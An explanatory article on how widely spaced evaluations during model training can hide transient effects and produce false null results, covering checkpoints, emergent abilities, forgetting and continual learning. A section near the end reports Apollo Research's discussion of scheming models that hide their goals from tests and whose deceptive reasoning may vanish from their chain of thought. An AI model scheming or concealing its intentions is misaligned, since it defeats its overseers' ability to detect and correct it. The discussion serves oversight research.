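# Evaluation intervals in model training: how coarse measurement hides effects and produces false nulls

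## Checkpoints, evaluation intervals and what they can miss

An evaluation interval is the number of training steps or tokens between two successive tests of a model during training. Researchers usually test copies of the model saved at chosen points and infer what happened in between. If the model changes slowly compared with the interval, there is little risk of error. If it changes quickly, the tests can't show when between them a behaviour appeared, and they miss any behaviour that appears and disappears between them. This matters most for null results, which are findings that two ways of training a model made no difference, or that nothing changed over some stretch of training. If the interval is long enough, researchers can get a null result even when there was a real difference or change.

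### Steps, checkpoints and schedules

A neural network computes with many numbers, called weights or parameters, and training changes them a little at a time. Each round of changes is a training step, or iteration. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle for a large language model. A forward pass runs a batch of data through the model and computes the loss, a measure of its error on that batch. A backward pass computes the gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would change the loss. The optimizer, part of the training program, then updates the weights using the gradients and running averages from earlier steps. A single step can process a lot of text. In Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training, 1,000 steps cover about 2.1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Measuring Structured Predictability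 in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026).

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at a given training step. Most checkpoints are saved so that a job can resume after a machine fails without repeating much work. *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report of failures as often as every 45 minutes in large-scale training. A recovery checkpoint also includes the optimizer's running averages, because training cannot resume properly without them. Han and colleagues put a full snapshot at 14 bytes per parameter, including 2 bytes for the weights the model computes with. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a recovery checkpoint therefore takes 98 gigabytes, while a copy saved only for testing takes 14.

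The evaluation schedule is the list of steps at which someone tests the model. It often follows the checkpoint schedule because the tests are run on saved copies, but it doesn't have to. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) tests each run every 100 steps, recording loss and accuracy among other things, without saving any checkpoints. It later repeats each run exactly, using the same seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices), and saves the model only at chosen steps. Either the compute needed for testing or the storage needed for checkpoints can therefore be the reason that tests are far apart.

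Frequent checkpoints take up a lot of storage. Wang and colleagues analysed 154 checkpoints per Pythia model, which occupy 24 gigabytes for the 70-million-parameter model and 436 gigabytes for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Saving the larger model at every one of its 143,000 steps would take roughly 400 terabytes. Writing checkpoints also slows training. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which it took up to 12% of total training time, and 43% in extreme cases. *BitSnap* (2025) describes one save every few hundred iterations as typical.

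Running the tests also takes compute and money. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) notes that HELM, a broad suite of language-model tests, could take over 4,000 GPU hours for a single model, and repeating it during training would add to that. Agent benchmarks have a model carry out tasks over many actions. One run of the GAIA agent benchmark on a frontier model can cost $2,829, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). At that price, running it a hundred times during training would cost about $283,000.

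One compromise is to take measurements that need little compute often and those that need more compute rarely. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports evaluation loss at frequent intervals but agent benchmarks at only four steps (200, 600, 800 and 1,396). Loss was a poor proxy for benchmark performance. It reached its minimum near step 600 for three variants of the method, yet two of them had their best benchmark average at step 1,396.

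Current evaluation schedules vary widely. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) tests a model at the start of a short training run and again after 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 iterations. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) tests 10 checkpoints of the language model OLMo 3 7B over 6 trillion tokens and 14 of Apertus 8B over 15 trillion. The tests are about 600 billion tokens apart on average for OLMo and more than a trillion apart for Apertus.

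Many schedules are deliberately uneven because models tend to change fastest early in training. Pythia has checkpoints at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) also uses a fine-grained phase followed by a coarse one. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which tracks how a model's neurons respond to particular concepts, found that the profile moved 2.4 times as far over 1,000 steps early in training as over 1,000 steps late in training. Evenly spaced checkpoints therefore record early changes more coarsely than later ones.

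### Two conditions that look alike

Suppose the same model is trained under two conditions, A and B, for example on two different datasets. Some behaviour first appears at step 12 under A and at step 38 under B, so its onset differs by 26 steps. In both conditions, the share of test questions on which the model shows the behaviour rises evenly from 0% to 100% within five steps and stays there.

A researcher who tests both models every 50 steps reads 0% at step 0 and 100% at step 50 for A, and exactly the same for B. The readings still match at step 100 and at every test after it. An honest write-up would report no difference between the conditions. Tests every 5 steps give this instead:

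| Step | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Condition B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 100% | 100% |

In four consecutive tests, from step 20 to step 35, one model shows the behaviour on every question and the other shows it on none. The models and questions are the same as before, and only the interval between tests has changed. Testing every 25 steps would also have shown this difference, but in only one test.

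Coarse testing could also hide differences between the models in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025). These are small transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) that learn to solve regression problems from examples. The researchers varied the number of distinct tasks in the training data and recorded the step at which each model did best on tasks from outside that set. For 24, 32 and 46 training tasks, the best steps were about 3,030, 3,180 and 3,300. If the models were tested every 1,000 steps, all three would fall between the tests at 3,000 and 4,000. The gaps may not be real, since the figures come from smoothed curves and one seed, but with tests that far apart the researchers would not have seen any gaps to investigate.

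### The odds of missing a change

Let D be the evaluation interval, so that tests occur every D training steps. To work out how unlucky the researcher with the 50-step schedule was, suppose that the schedule as a whole is placed at random relative to the change.

Two onsets lie d steps apart, with d smaller than D. The tests can separate them only if a mark lands between them. Slide the ruler along by one full interval, and a mark lies inside the stretch of length d for a fraction d/D of the positions. Hence:

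Probability that both onsets fall in the same interval = 1 − d/D

With d = 26 and D = 50 this comes to 48%. Tests at steps 20 and 70 would have exposed the difference. When d is at least D, some test always falls between the onsets or on one of them, so testing every 5 steps would always have revealed a gap of 26. The formula treats each change as instant. In this example, a test that lands while B is still rising would also show a difference, so the chance of identical readings throughout falls to 1 − 31/50, or 38%.

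The same ruler deals with a transient effect, a change that appears during training and has gone again by a later step. If it lasts w steps, with w smaller than D:

Probability that a test lands inside the effect = w/D

If evaluations run every 50 steps, an effect that lasts 10 steps has a one-in-five chance of showing up. In the later part of a Pythia run, where checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, a 100-step effect has a one-in-ten chance. Even if an evaluation catches the effect, it appears as a single reading out of line with its neighbours, which a researcher may well dismiss as noise.

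Some effects appear during training and disappear before it ends. In the regression experiments, models with 16 to 128 training tasks first came close to ridge regression, a general method that also works on unfamiliar tasks, and then moved to a method specialised to their training tasks. Models with very few training tasks went directly to the specialised method. Carroll and colleagues could see this difference because they had 2,203 checkpoints over 150,000 steps, one every 100 steps plus a logarithmic series densest at the start. Testing only the finished models would have shown a specialised method in both groups, but not that one group had first approached ridge regression.

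A sparse checkpoint schedule loses less when the signal lasts longer. *Loss Knows Best* (2026) looks for annotation errors in videos by tracking the loss on the footage across a model's checkpoints. On a set of surgical videos, using every checkpoint gave a score of 92.0 for detecting wrong labels, where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. Using only every tenth checkpoint still gave 85.7. Wrong labels tend to produce a disagreement that persists over long portions of training, so most of the checkpoints are redundant. The signal from errors in the order of events depends more on the particular checkpoint, and the paper warns that using far fewer checkpoints can greatly reduce sensitivity to these errors.

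### What a coarse null still establishes

None of this makes the 50-step result worthless. Both models read 0% at step 0 and 100% at step 50. If each of them changed once and for good, both onsets lie between those two steps. For any interval, then:

Difference between two single, lasting changes seen in the same interval < D

That is a real finding with a stated bound, and it is enough for many questions. For example, tests 50 steps apart can show whether a dataset delays a behaviour by 10,000 steps, so testing every 5 steps is unnecessary.

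Statisticians call it interval censoring when an observer knows that an event fell between two observations but not exactly when. In the cancer trials that *PIONEER* (2026) models, nobody can observe a tumour's progression until the patient's next visit, so its date is known only to within the gap between visits. *Multi-state Models For Disease Histories Based On Longitudinal Data* (2025), a study of kidney disease, dated such events first at the middle of the gap and then at its end, and got similar estimates of risk. That is reassuring for a slow disease with a median of 1.44 years between measurements, but it would be less so for a change in training that takes five steps out of fifty.

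The kidney data also show how the assumption of random position can fail. The median time between observations was 1.46 years for healthy people and 0.27 years for severely ill people, so how often people were measured depended on their health, which was what was being studied. An experimenter who adds tests where a change seems likely creates the same dependence. The formulas must then use the local value of D, and the bound is tight in some stretches and loose in others.

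The bound of 50 steps holds only if each model has a single, lasting onset. Suppose tests come every 50 steps, and model A acquires a behaviour at step 3, loses it by step 40 and regains it at step 60, while model B acquires it once, at step 90. Both score 0%, 0% and 100% at steps 0, 50 and 100, yet their first onsets are 87 steps apart. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* studies grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data, and finds runs whose accuracy falls back below the 95% threshold long after the jump. Its selection rule therefore uses the first crossing of the threshold, regardless of whether accuracy is above it at a given moment. A sparse schedule can show only the first test at which accuracy was above the threshold, so it can miss an earlier crossing.

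Checkpoint spacing can limit how closely a change can be dated even when the measurement is precise. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, the typical movement between neighbouring checkpoints was several times the instrument's unit of resolution. The instrument could have detected the smaller changes between more closely spaced checkpoints, but with the checkpoints available, changes could be dated only to within 1,000 steps.

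Some quantities depend on the checkpoint interval because researchers compute them from the difference between one checkpoint and the next. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) extracts the main directions in which a small network changes during training. The overlap between the five leading directions found with checkpoints every 100 steps and those found at wider spacings (1 would mean the same directions) fell to 0.850 at 200 steps, 0.743 at 500 and 0.527 at 1,000. Nothing makes the 100-step result more correct than the others, so two researchers who picked different spacings could disagree about the same run without either making a mistake. Carroll and colleagues similarly found that evenly spaced and logarithmically spaced checkpoints from the same runs gave fairly different pictures of how the models developed.

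### Why more seeds may not help

Experimenters usually guard against flukes by repeating a run with different seeds. This helps detect a transient effect only if the effect's timing relative to the tests varies from run to run. If the timing varies at random, the chance of catching the effect at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − w/D)^n, where w is the effect's duration and D is the interval between tests. For a 10-step effect and a 50-step interval, ten runs raise the chance from 20% to 89%.

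Tests can miss an effect every time if their schedule is tied to the event that causes it. Suppose the training program tests the model every 50 steps and switches to new data right after each test. Each switch causes a 30-step dip in some older skill, for instance because the model briefly forgets an earlier task. The test at step 50 comes just before a dip, and the dip is over by the test at step 100. The formula for random positions would give a 60% chance of catching it, but the actual chance is zero, however many seeds are run.

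If anything, repeating the run with different seeds makes the problem worse. Averaging over seeds removes errors that differ between runs, but the error from the timing of the tests is the same in every run. Ten runs can therefore agree closely, with small error bars, and make researchers more confident in the wrong conclusion that the skill held steady. This can easily happen by accident, because people tend to schedule tests, data changes and learning-rate changes at round numbers of steps, so they often fall on the same ones.

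### Two readings of a null

When two conditions score the same at every evaluation, the conditions may not differ, or the measurement may have been unable to detect a difference. The measurement includes the evaluation schedule, the test questions and the scoring rule. A long interval between evaluations can hide a real effect, and so can a score already at its ceiling or floor. Matching scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, so other evidence is needed.

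A method that works on an easier question can still miss a finer effect. *Did the Grid Erase the Event?* (2026), on AI models of medical recordings, constructs a data stream with a gap and tests what a program can still recover from the rest. The program scored 0.915 on a coarse target, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a finer target, which depended on what happened inside the gap, it scored 0.524, indistinguishable from chance. Only a marker from outside the stream recovered the finer target in full. The researchers had built the gap so that the stream held no information about the finer target, which guaranteed that the program would fail on it. Anyone who had checked the method only on the coarse target would have concluded that it worked, and might then have mistaken the chance-level result on the finer one for evidence that there was no difference to find.

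Sometimes a second measurement from the same run is enough to choose between two explanations for the same result. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its attempts, a flat reward curve can mean that learning has collapsed or that the reward is lagging behind the model's real ability. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a lag of about 50 to 100 steps. Engineers can distinguish the two cases by tracking the share of groups in which all attempts at a problem earned the same reward, since such groups give the model nothing to learn from. An engineer who watches only the reward and stops the run after 50 flat steps may be stopping a model that is still improving.

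## The case for evaluating rarely

People who are about to release a model mostly need to know how that model behaves. Users never interact with earlier checkpoints, so bad behaviour that training removed before release did them no harm. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, acknowledges this in a LessWrong post, even though the post argues for outside inspection of training runs. It gives the example of a checkpoint that often used slurs, which is irrelevant to safety if the released model no longer uses them.

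Supporters of wide intervals also expect most change to be gradual. If a score climbs slowly from 40% to 60% over 100,000 steps, a test at each end is enough to estimate it anywhere in between, and fifty more tests would mostly confirm the estimate.

Evaluating often also divides a limited number of graded answers among more checkpoints. Suppose a team can grade 1,000 answers, and the model's true score is about 50%. If the team uses them all on the final model, the standard error (the typical error from the luck of which questions came up) is 1.6 percentage points. If it divides them among 20 checkpoints, each score rests on 50 answers and has a standard error of 7.1 points. Each score is then less than a quarter as precise, and 19 of the 20 are for models that nobody will use.

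### Smooth improvement, sudden scores

The best-known argument that change is gradual comes from research on model size, not training time. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities" that small models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire all at once. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

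Suppose a task has an answer of L tokens, such as the digits of a sum, and the model earns a point only if every token is right. If it gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, then:

Probability of an exact match ≈ p^L

The expected number of wrong tokens is L × (1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For a ten-token answer, equal improvements in p have very unequal effects on the exact-match score:

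| Accuracy per token | Exact match | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 0.65 | 1.3% | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 10.7% | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | 0.5 |

The model improves by the same amount from each row to the next, but its exact-match score barely rises at first and then jumps from about 11% to about 60%. Tokens in a real answer aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula reproduces the shape of the published jumps.

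They then tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. On answers of four or five digits, accuracy appeared to jump with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models beat chance on exact accuracy, which a short test had been too coarse to show. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, two all-or-nothing scores accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives a point only when the right option gets the highest probability.

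Another of their explanations is that researchers had tested too few large models. OpenAI offered four GPT-3 sizes at the time, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest was 26 times the size of the next largest, with nothing in between. Widely spaced measurements can therefore make a smooth climb look like a leap, or hide a real leap.

A researcher who tests rarely should choose the score carefully. Suppose a model's answers are ten tokens long, with independent errors, and its per-token accuracy rises steadily from 0.80 at one test to 0.95 at the next. Halfway between the tests, per-token accuracy is 0.875, so about 26% of answers are exact matches. Averaging the two exact-match scores would give 35%. Averaging the per-token accuracies first and then raising the result to the tenth power gives the correct figure. A wide interval does little harm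 here if the researcher records per-token accuracy, which changes smoothly.

### What later work disputes

Schaeffer and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes, so their results don't show that a single model changes smoothly as it trains. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) come closer to testing this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, and plotted scores on 12 datasets against the training loss. On eight datasets, the scores improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, two of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, the scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then gradually improved.

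All-or-nothing scoring doesn't seem to explain the flat stretch. On the two exam datasets, Du and colleagues also measured the probability the model assigned to the right answer, which can rise by any small amount, and it began to rise at about the same loss. A third measure, the Brier score (the squared error of the model's probabilities), improved even before the threshold, though they argue that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a model has got better at the task.

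The result is stronger evidence against forecasting than against wide evaluation intervals. Nobody could have predicted the improvement by extending the flat part of the curve. But the climb was gradual once it began, so tests on either side of the threshold would have shown it, leaving only its starting point uncertain.

The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* rejects the claim that the jumps disappear when the metric changes. It cites tasks where discontinuities remain, such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script. It also questions how Schaeffer and colleagues counted emergent abilities in BIG-Bench. Their score divides the overall range of results by the typical change between neighbouring models. If four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the emergence score would be 85 divided by 10, or 8.5, which is too low for the ability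 to count as emergent despite the final jump of 70 points.

Different seeds can also produce sharply different results. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trains small models on addition and tests them on longer sums. Across seeds, the results fall into separate clusters instead of spreading around an average. The clusters remain when the score is continuous (the loss on the worst token in the answer), so a pass/fail threshold can't be the whole cause. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) claims that several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary, shift abruptly at the same point in training.

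*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested and repeats the explanation that the choice of metric can make gradual change look sudden. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the choice of metric also depends on what it means to master the task. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so a user may care about exact matches even if accuracy on individual digits improves smoothly. The safest conclusion is that Schaeffer and colleagues explained many apparent jumps but did not show that all change is gradual. Anyone who relies on smoothness to justify a wide interval needs evidence that the particular behaviour changes smoothly.

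### How often Anthropic's policy calls for tests

Developers have to turn such arguments into rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, such as models that could help people make biological weapons. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, sets the reporting interval in calendar time: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." Each report includes evaluation results for all publicly deployed models, and for internal models that could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports.

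Anthropic's policy requires a separate analysis in between when the company publicly releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It also requires one when the company finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those models, and the company then has 30 days to publish. The policy sets no interval in steps, tokens or compute for retesting a model during training.

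An earlier version, 2.0 from October 2024, did tie testing to scale. It called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements from post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training on text). Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computation, so tripling both the computation and the algorithms' efficiency is a ninefold increase. Even this interval was wide. For a model of fixed size, computation grows in proportion to the tokens processed, so a fourfold interval ending at the last step would have begun a quarter of the way through the run.

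The six-month limit replaced an earlier limit of three months, and the reasons for the change are good evidence that frequent evaluation takes effort away from other work. Anthropic found that the shorter interval made teams put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. On a web page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) adds that one round of evaluations finished three days late and improved because teams used the extra time to refine elicitation, which means finding prompts and methods that bring out a model's full ability. Some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best. A test without such techniques can miss an ability the model has, even if teams run it more often.

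This is Anthropic's account of its own deadlines, and it has obvious reasons to prefer fewer of them, but the trade-off is real. One set of its evaluations was also not designed to establish a safety margin for further scaling. Anthropic considered the risk minimal, partly because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions in future.

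No rule requires mid-training tests, but Apollo Research says developers already examine their own training runs to various degrees. Its post also weakens the objection from cost, because tests of earlier checkpoints can run while training continues, whereas a test of the final model delays the release.

### Correct answers that training lost

The argument from the final model is weaker if training also removes abilities that people want. Li, Xu and colleagues (*Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, 2026) looked for such losses in three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 4,000 mathematics problems, once by reinforcement learning and once by supervised fine-tuning (training on worked answers). They saved eight checkpoints per run and tested each on several benchmarks, always taking the most probable next token so that random sampling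 would not change the answers.

For every question, they recorded whether any checkpoint had answered it correctly and whether the final one did. These are the results for the general 7-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning:

| Benchmark | Correct at the end | Correct at some checkpoint | Lost by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 39.7% | 58.7% | 19.0% |
| MATH-500 | 73.8% | 89.6% | 15.8% |
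| GPQA-Diamond | 33.8% | 74.7% | 40.9% |
| TheoremQA | 37.4% | 59.3% | 21.9% |

The last column gives the loss as a share of all questions, while the paper's abstract gives it as a share of the final checkpoint's errors, which is a larger figure. On MATH-500, the final checkpoint failed 26.2% of the questions, and an earlier checkpoint had solved 60% of those.

The GPQA-Diamond figure should be heavily discounted because the questions are multiple choice. A program that guessed independently among four options at each of eight checkpoints would get 90% of the questions right at least once but only 25% right at the last one, so it would appear to have forgotten 65% of the test. TheoremQA is better evidence because its 800 questions have no answer options, and the loss there was still more than 20%.

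Some of the other losses may be checkpoint noise, in which small changes to the weights switch a borderline answer between right and wrong. On one problem from the AIME mathematics competition, the success rate ranged from 50% to 78% across six checkpoints. A single answer from each checkpoint is weak evidence of how well the model does on such a problem.

Li and colleagues ran another experiment that deals with this objection better. They gave the model 64 attempts at each problem, either all from the final checkpoint or divided among all eight checkpoints. If the success rate on each problem were the same at every checkpoint, dividing the attempts would make no difference. Dividing them raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer by more than 19 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, 13 on AMC (another competition) and 4 on the 2025 AIME. An AIME set has only 30 problems,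 so the gains were about six problems in 2024 and one in 2025. But dividing the attempts helped on all three tests, and it also helped a model from a different family, DeepSeek-Math-7B.

It is less clear why the model loses these answers. Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improves reasoning but weakens skills such as understanding the question. In a sample of wrong answers, non-reasoning errors rose from 42.6% to 45.4% of the total after training. However, the model made fewer errors on all three benchmarks in the sample, so the larger share doesn't necessarily mean more misunderstandings.

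A developer that ships only the last checkpoint can fairly reply that its users get the final score, whatever an earlier checkpoint could do. The final score is enough for predicting how the product will perform, but not for claims about what the training taught or for choosing which checkpoint to ship. Even comparing only the first and last models can show some of the abilities lost in training if researchers keep the answers to individual questions. OpenR1-7B, for example, scored 56.6% on OlympiadBench against 42.5% for the model it was built from, yet on 9.2% of all the benchmark's questions, the older model was right and OpenR1-7B was wrong.

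### What a final model might conceal

Testing the final model can easily reveal lost mathematics answers, but it may miss scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend and deliberately hides its intentions or abilities. A scheming model can pass a test by behaving well during it. Apollo Research therefore proposes that third parties assess training runs by examining intermediate checkpoints, training data and the developer's response to warning signs.

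A scheming checkpoint escapes detection only if it is competent enough to avoid visible misbehaviour while its developers have effective oversight, and its reasoning is too obscure for them to work out what it would do in other circumstances. Looking at earlier checkpoints helps only if one of them is easier to catch than the final model.

The post plausibly explains how that could happen. A model that has just learned to behave well for strategic reasons may need to work through the strategy in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. Later it may no longer need to write this down, especially if training penalises long reasoning. Training may also penalise the model's clumsier misbehaviour and leave a more cautious schemer. Developers could make this worse by training the model on nicer-looking reasoning whenever they find something alarming.

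Much of this is speculative. The post's author acknowledges that nobody has yet seen schemers emerge in the wild and that it isn't clear how to test for them, even with perfect access. He or she is "very uncertain", but sees a more than about 50% chance that scheming would be detectable during training and much harder to detect afterwards. On one of Apollo's test suites, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 mentioned less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested, perhaps because it recognised the tests too easily to need to write it down. But that explanation is a guess, and the comparison is between two released models rather than two checkpoints from one training run. Apollo also intends to do such assessments itself, so it has an interest in demand for them.

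The proposal has three levels of access for outside evaluators: testing checkpoints, inspecting the training data, or reviewing a log of the developer's decisions during the run. Checkpoint tests reveal the least but are the easiest to start, because the developer can run the evaluators' tests on its own machines. They can miss a revealing phase that is short compared with the interval between checkpoints. For a pilot study of training data, the post suggests finding two checkpoints that are very close together but behave quite differently, and sharing only the data used between them. Closer checkpoints leave less data for the developer to reveal and fewer possible causes of the difference.

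### When a test at the end is enough

Apollo's own rule sensibly limits the testing of earlier checkpoints to properties that are hard to verify in the final model but feasible to verify during training. For a property that testers can readily bring out, such as the use of slurs, a thorough test of the final model is enough. Such a test is also enough for a buyer who wants to know how many mathematics problems the model solves.

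The case for evaluating rarely fails when the question is about the course of training, because even an excellent test of the final model can't answer it. Such a test can't show, for instance, which of two datasets helps a model learn a skill sooner. It also can't show a temporary drop in performance such as the stability gap, in which a model briefly gets worse at old tasks when it starts learning a new one.

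Even a developer who only wants to know about the final model needs a test that can detect the answer. A model that gets each token right 60% of the time on the ten-token task would produce a perfect answer about 0.6% of the time, so on a test of 100 questions it would score zero more often than not. A developer who looked only at that score might conclude that the model hadn't begun to learn the task. Counting correct tokens in the same 100 answers would show that it was getting about six out of ten right.

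## The case for evaluating at every step

The case for frequent testing rests largely on a finding from continual learning, the study of models that learn tasks one after another. Such models tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Researchers normally judged methods for reducing it by testing the model each time it finished a task. *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) instead tested the model after every training step. Accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply as soon as a new task began, then recovered at least partly by the time the new task ended. The paper called this temporary loss the stability gap.

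### What the extra tests showed

De Lange and colleagues mostly studied experience replay, which stores some examples from old tasks and mixes them into the training data for each new one. In one experiment, Split-MiniImagenet, a network learns to recognise 100 kinds of object in 20 tasks of five kinds each. They varied the evaluation interval, which they call the evaluation periodicity, from 1 training step to 1,000.

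The standard score in the field is average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training. It depends only on the final model, so they added two scores based on the model's worst moments:

Minimum accuracy (min-ACC) = the lowest accuracy on each old task at any test since the model finished learning it, averaged over the old tasks

Worst-case accuracy (WC-ACC) = (1/k) × accuracy on the current task + (1 − 1/k) × min-ACC

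Here k is the number of tasks so far. At the end of a task, WC-ACC can't be higher than average accuracy, because it replaces the present accuracy on each old task with the lowest. On Split-MiniImagenet, average accuracy was 32.9%. The worst-case scores, averaged over five seeds, were much lower:

| Steps between tests | min-ACC | WC-ACC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.1% | 6.7% |
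| 1,000 | 3.6% | 7.1% |

Tests at every step showed that accuracy on a typical old task fell almost to zero at some point. Tasks can reach their lowest points at different times, so accuracy wasn't necessarily that low on all of them at once.

Most of the gap is visible even in the bottom row, which suggests that it was missed mainly because models were tested only at the ends of tasks. But that row is hard to interpret, because a Split-MiniImagenet task lasts only about 200 steps. An interval of 1,000 steps would skip whole tasks, and De Lange and colleagues don't explain how they applied it. The 100-step row is safer evidence, with about two tests per task and a WC-ACC of 6.7%. Some of the difference from 32.9% comes from comparing a minimum with a final score. The minimum from task-end tests alone would show how much, but De Lange and colleagues don't report it.

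Split-MNIST, in which a small network learns handwritten digits two at a time, shows the interval's effect more clearly. Min-ACC was 73.0% when the network was tested at every step, 77.4% when it was tested every 10 steps and 91.3% when it was tested every 100. Each task lasts about 500 steps, so even five tests per task overstated Min-ACC by 18 points. The misleading figure also varied less across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points against 4.4 for tests at every step, and running more seeds can't reveal a drop that always falls between the same two tests.

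On Split-CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs, the result depended more on the seed. De Lange and colleagues saw accuracy on the fourth task fall to zero in all five runs when they tested at every step. They missed that drop in two of the five when they tested every 100 steps.

They also checked whether the gap grows when the tasks are less alike. In Rotated-MNIST, a network learns all ten digits three times, with the images turned further each time. When they increased the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees, average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, but min-ACC fell by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%. Average accuracy alone would have greatly understated how much the larger rotation disrupted the network.

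### Why old skills drop before they recover

De Lange and colleagues explain the gap by splitting the gradient into two parts, one that improves the new task and one that protects the old tasks:

Total gradient = α × new-task gradient + (1 − α) × old-task gradient

The number α sets the balance between the old-task and new-task gradients. When a new task begins, the model has just finished learning the old ones, so its loss on the stored examples is about as low as training could make it and the old-task gradient is close to zero. For the first few steps, the weight changes come almost entirely from the new-task gradient. Those changes damage the old skills, which raises the loss on the stored examples and makes the old-task gradient grow. Once that gradient is large enough, the model starts to relearn what it lost.

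The same thing happens in a model with only two weights, x and y. Suppose the old-task loss is ½(x − y)² and the new-task loss is ½(x − 1)². Both weights start at 0, where the old-task loss is zero. If training minimises the sum of the two losses with a learning rate of 0.5, the first steps go like this:

| Step | x | y | Old-task loss | New-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
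| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.031 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.031 | 0.070 |
| 5 | 0.750 | 0.594 | 0.012 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.913 | 0.859 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

Only x moves at first, because the old-task gradient is zero when x and y are equal. Once they differ, that gradient pulls them back together while both approach 1. A researcher who tested only at steps 0 and 10 would see almost no change in the old-task loss.

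In the real networks, De Lange and colleagues measured the old-task gradient during replay on Split-MNIST and found it close to zero at the switches, as the explanation requires. The explanation also covers methods that store no old examples but penalise the model for moving away from its previous outputs or weights. At the switch the model hasn't moved yet, so the penalty has no effect on the first update. De Lange and colleagues tested three such methods, and all three had a stability gap.

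A fourth method, gradient episodic memory, fits less well. It changes any update that would increase the loss on stored examples. It had a substantial protective gradient at the switches, yet its gap was larger than that of ordinary replay. De Lange and colleagues leave this question open.

In their account, a model trained with replay loses some old skills and learns them again, whereas researchers had assumed that replay maintains them. Testing only at the end of each task can't show which process occurred.

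### What it costs to test at every step

On Split-MNIST, testing at every step requires about 500 times as many tests as testing once per task. Each test also takes longer as old tasks accumulate. With 1,000 test images per task, a test during the fifth task covers 5,000 images, while a training step uses 512.

Smaller tests would save time, so De Lange and colleagues measured how much less accurate the results would be. Min-ACC on Split-MNIST was 72.3% with all the test images, 73.0% with 1,000 per task and 69.4% with 100 per task. The smallest tests also exaggerated sudden drops. The largest fall within 100 successive tests averaged 27.8 points with 100 images per task, compared with 20.8 points with all the images. One would expect this from a score based on extremes, because an unlucky sample of images can produce a low point even if the model hasn't got worse. They settled on 1,000 images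 per task. The same check on Split-MiniImagenet is less informative because each task has only 500 test images.

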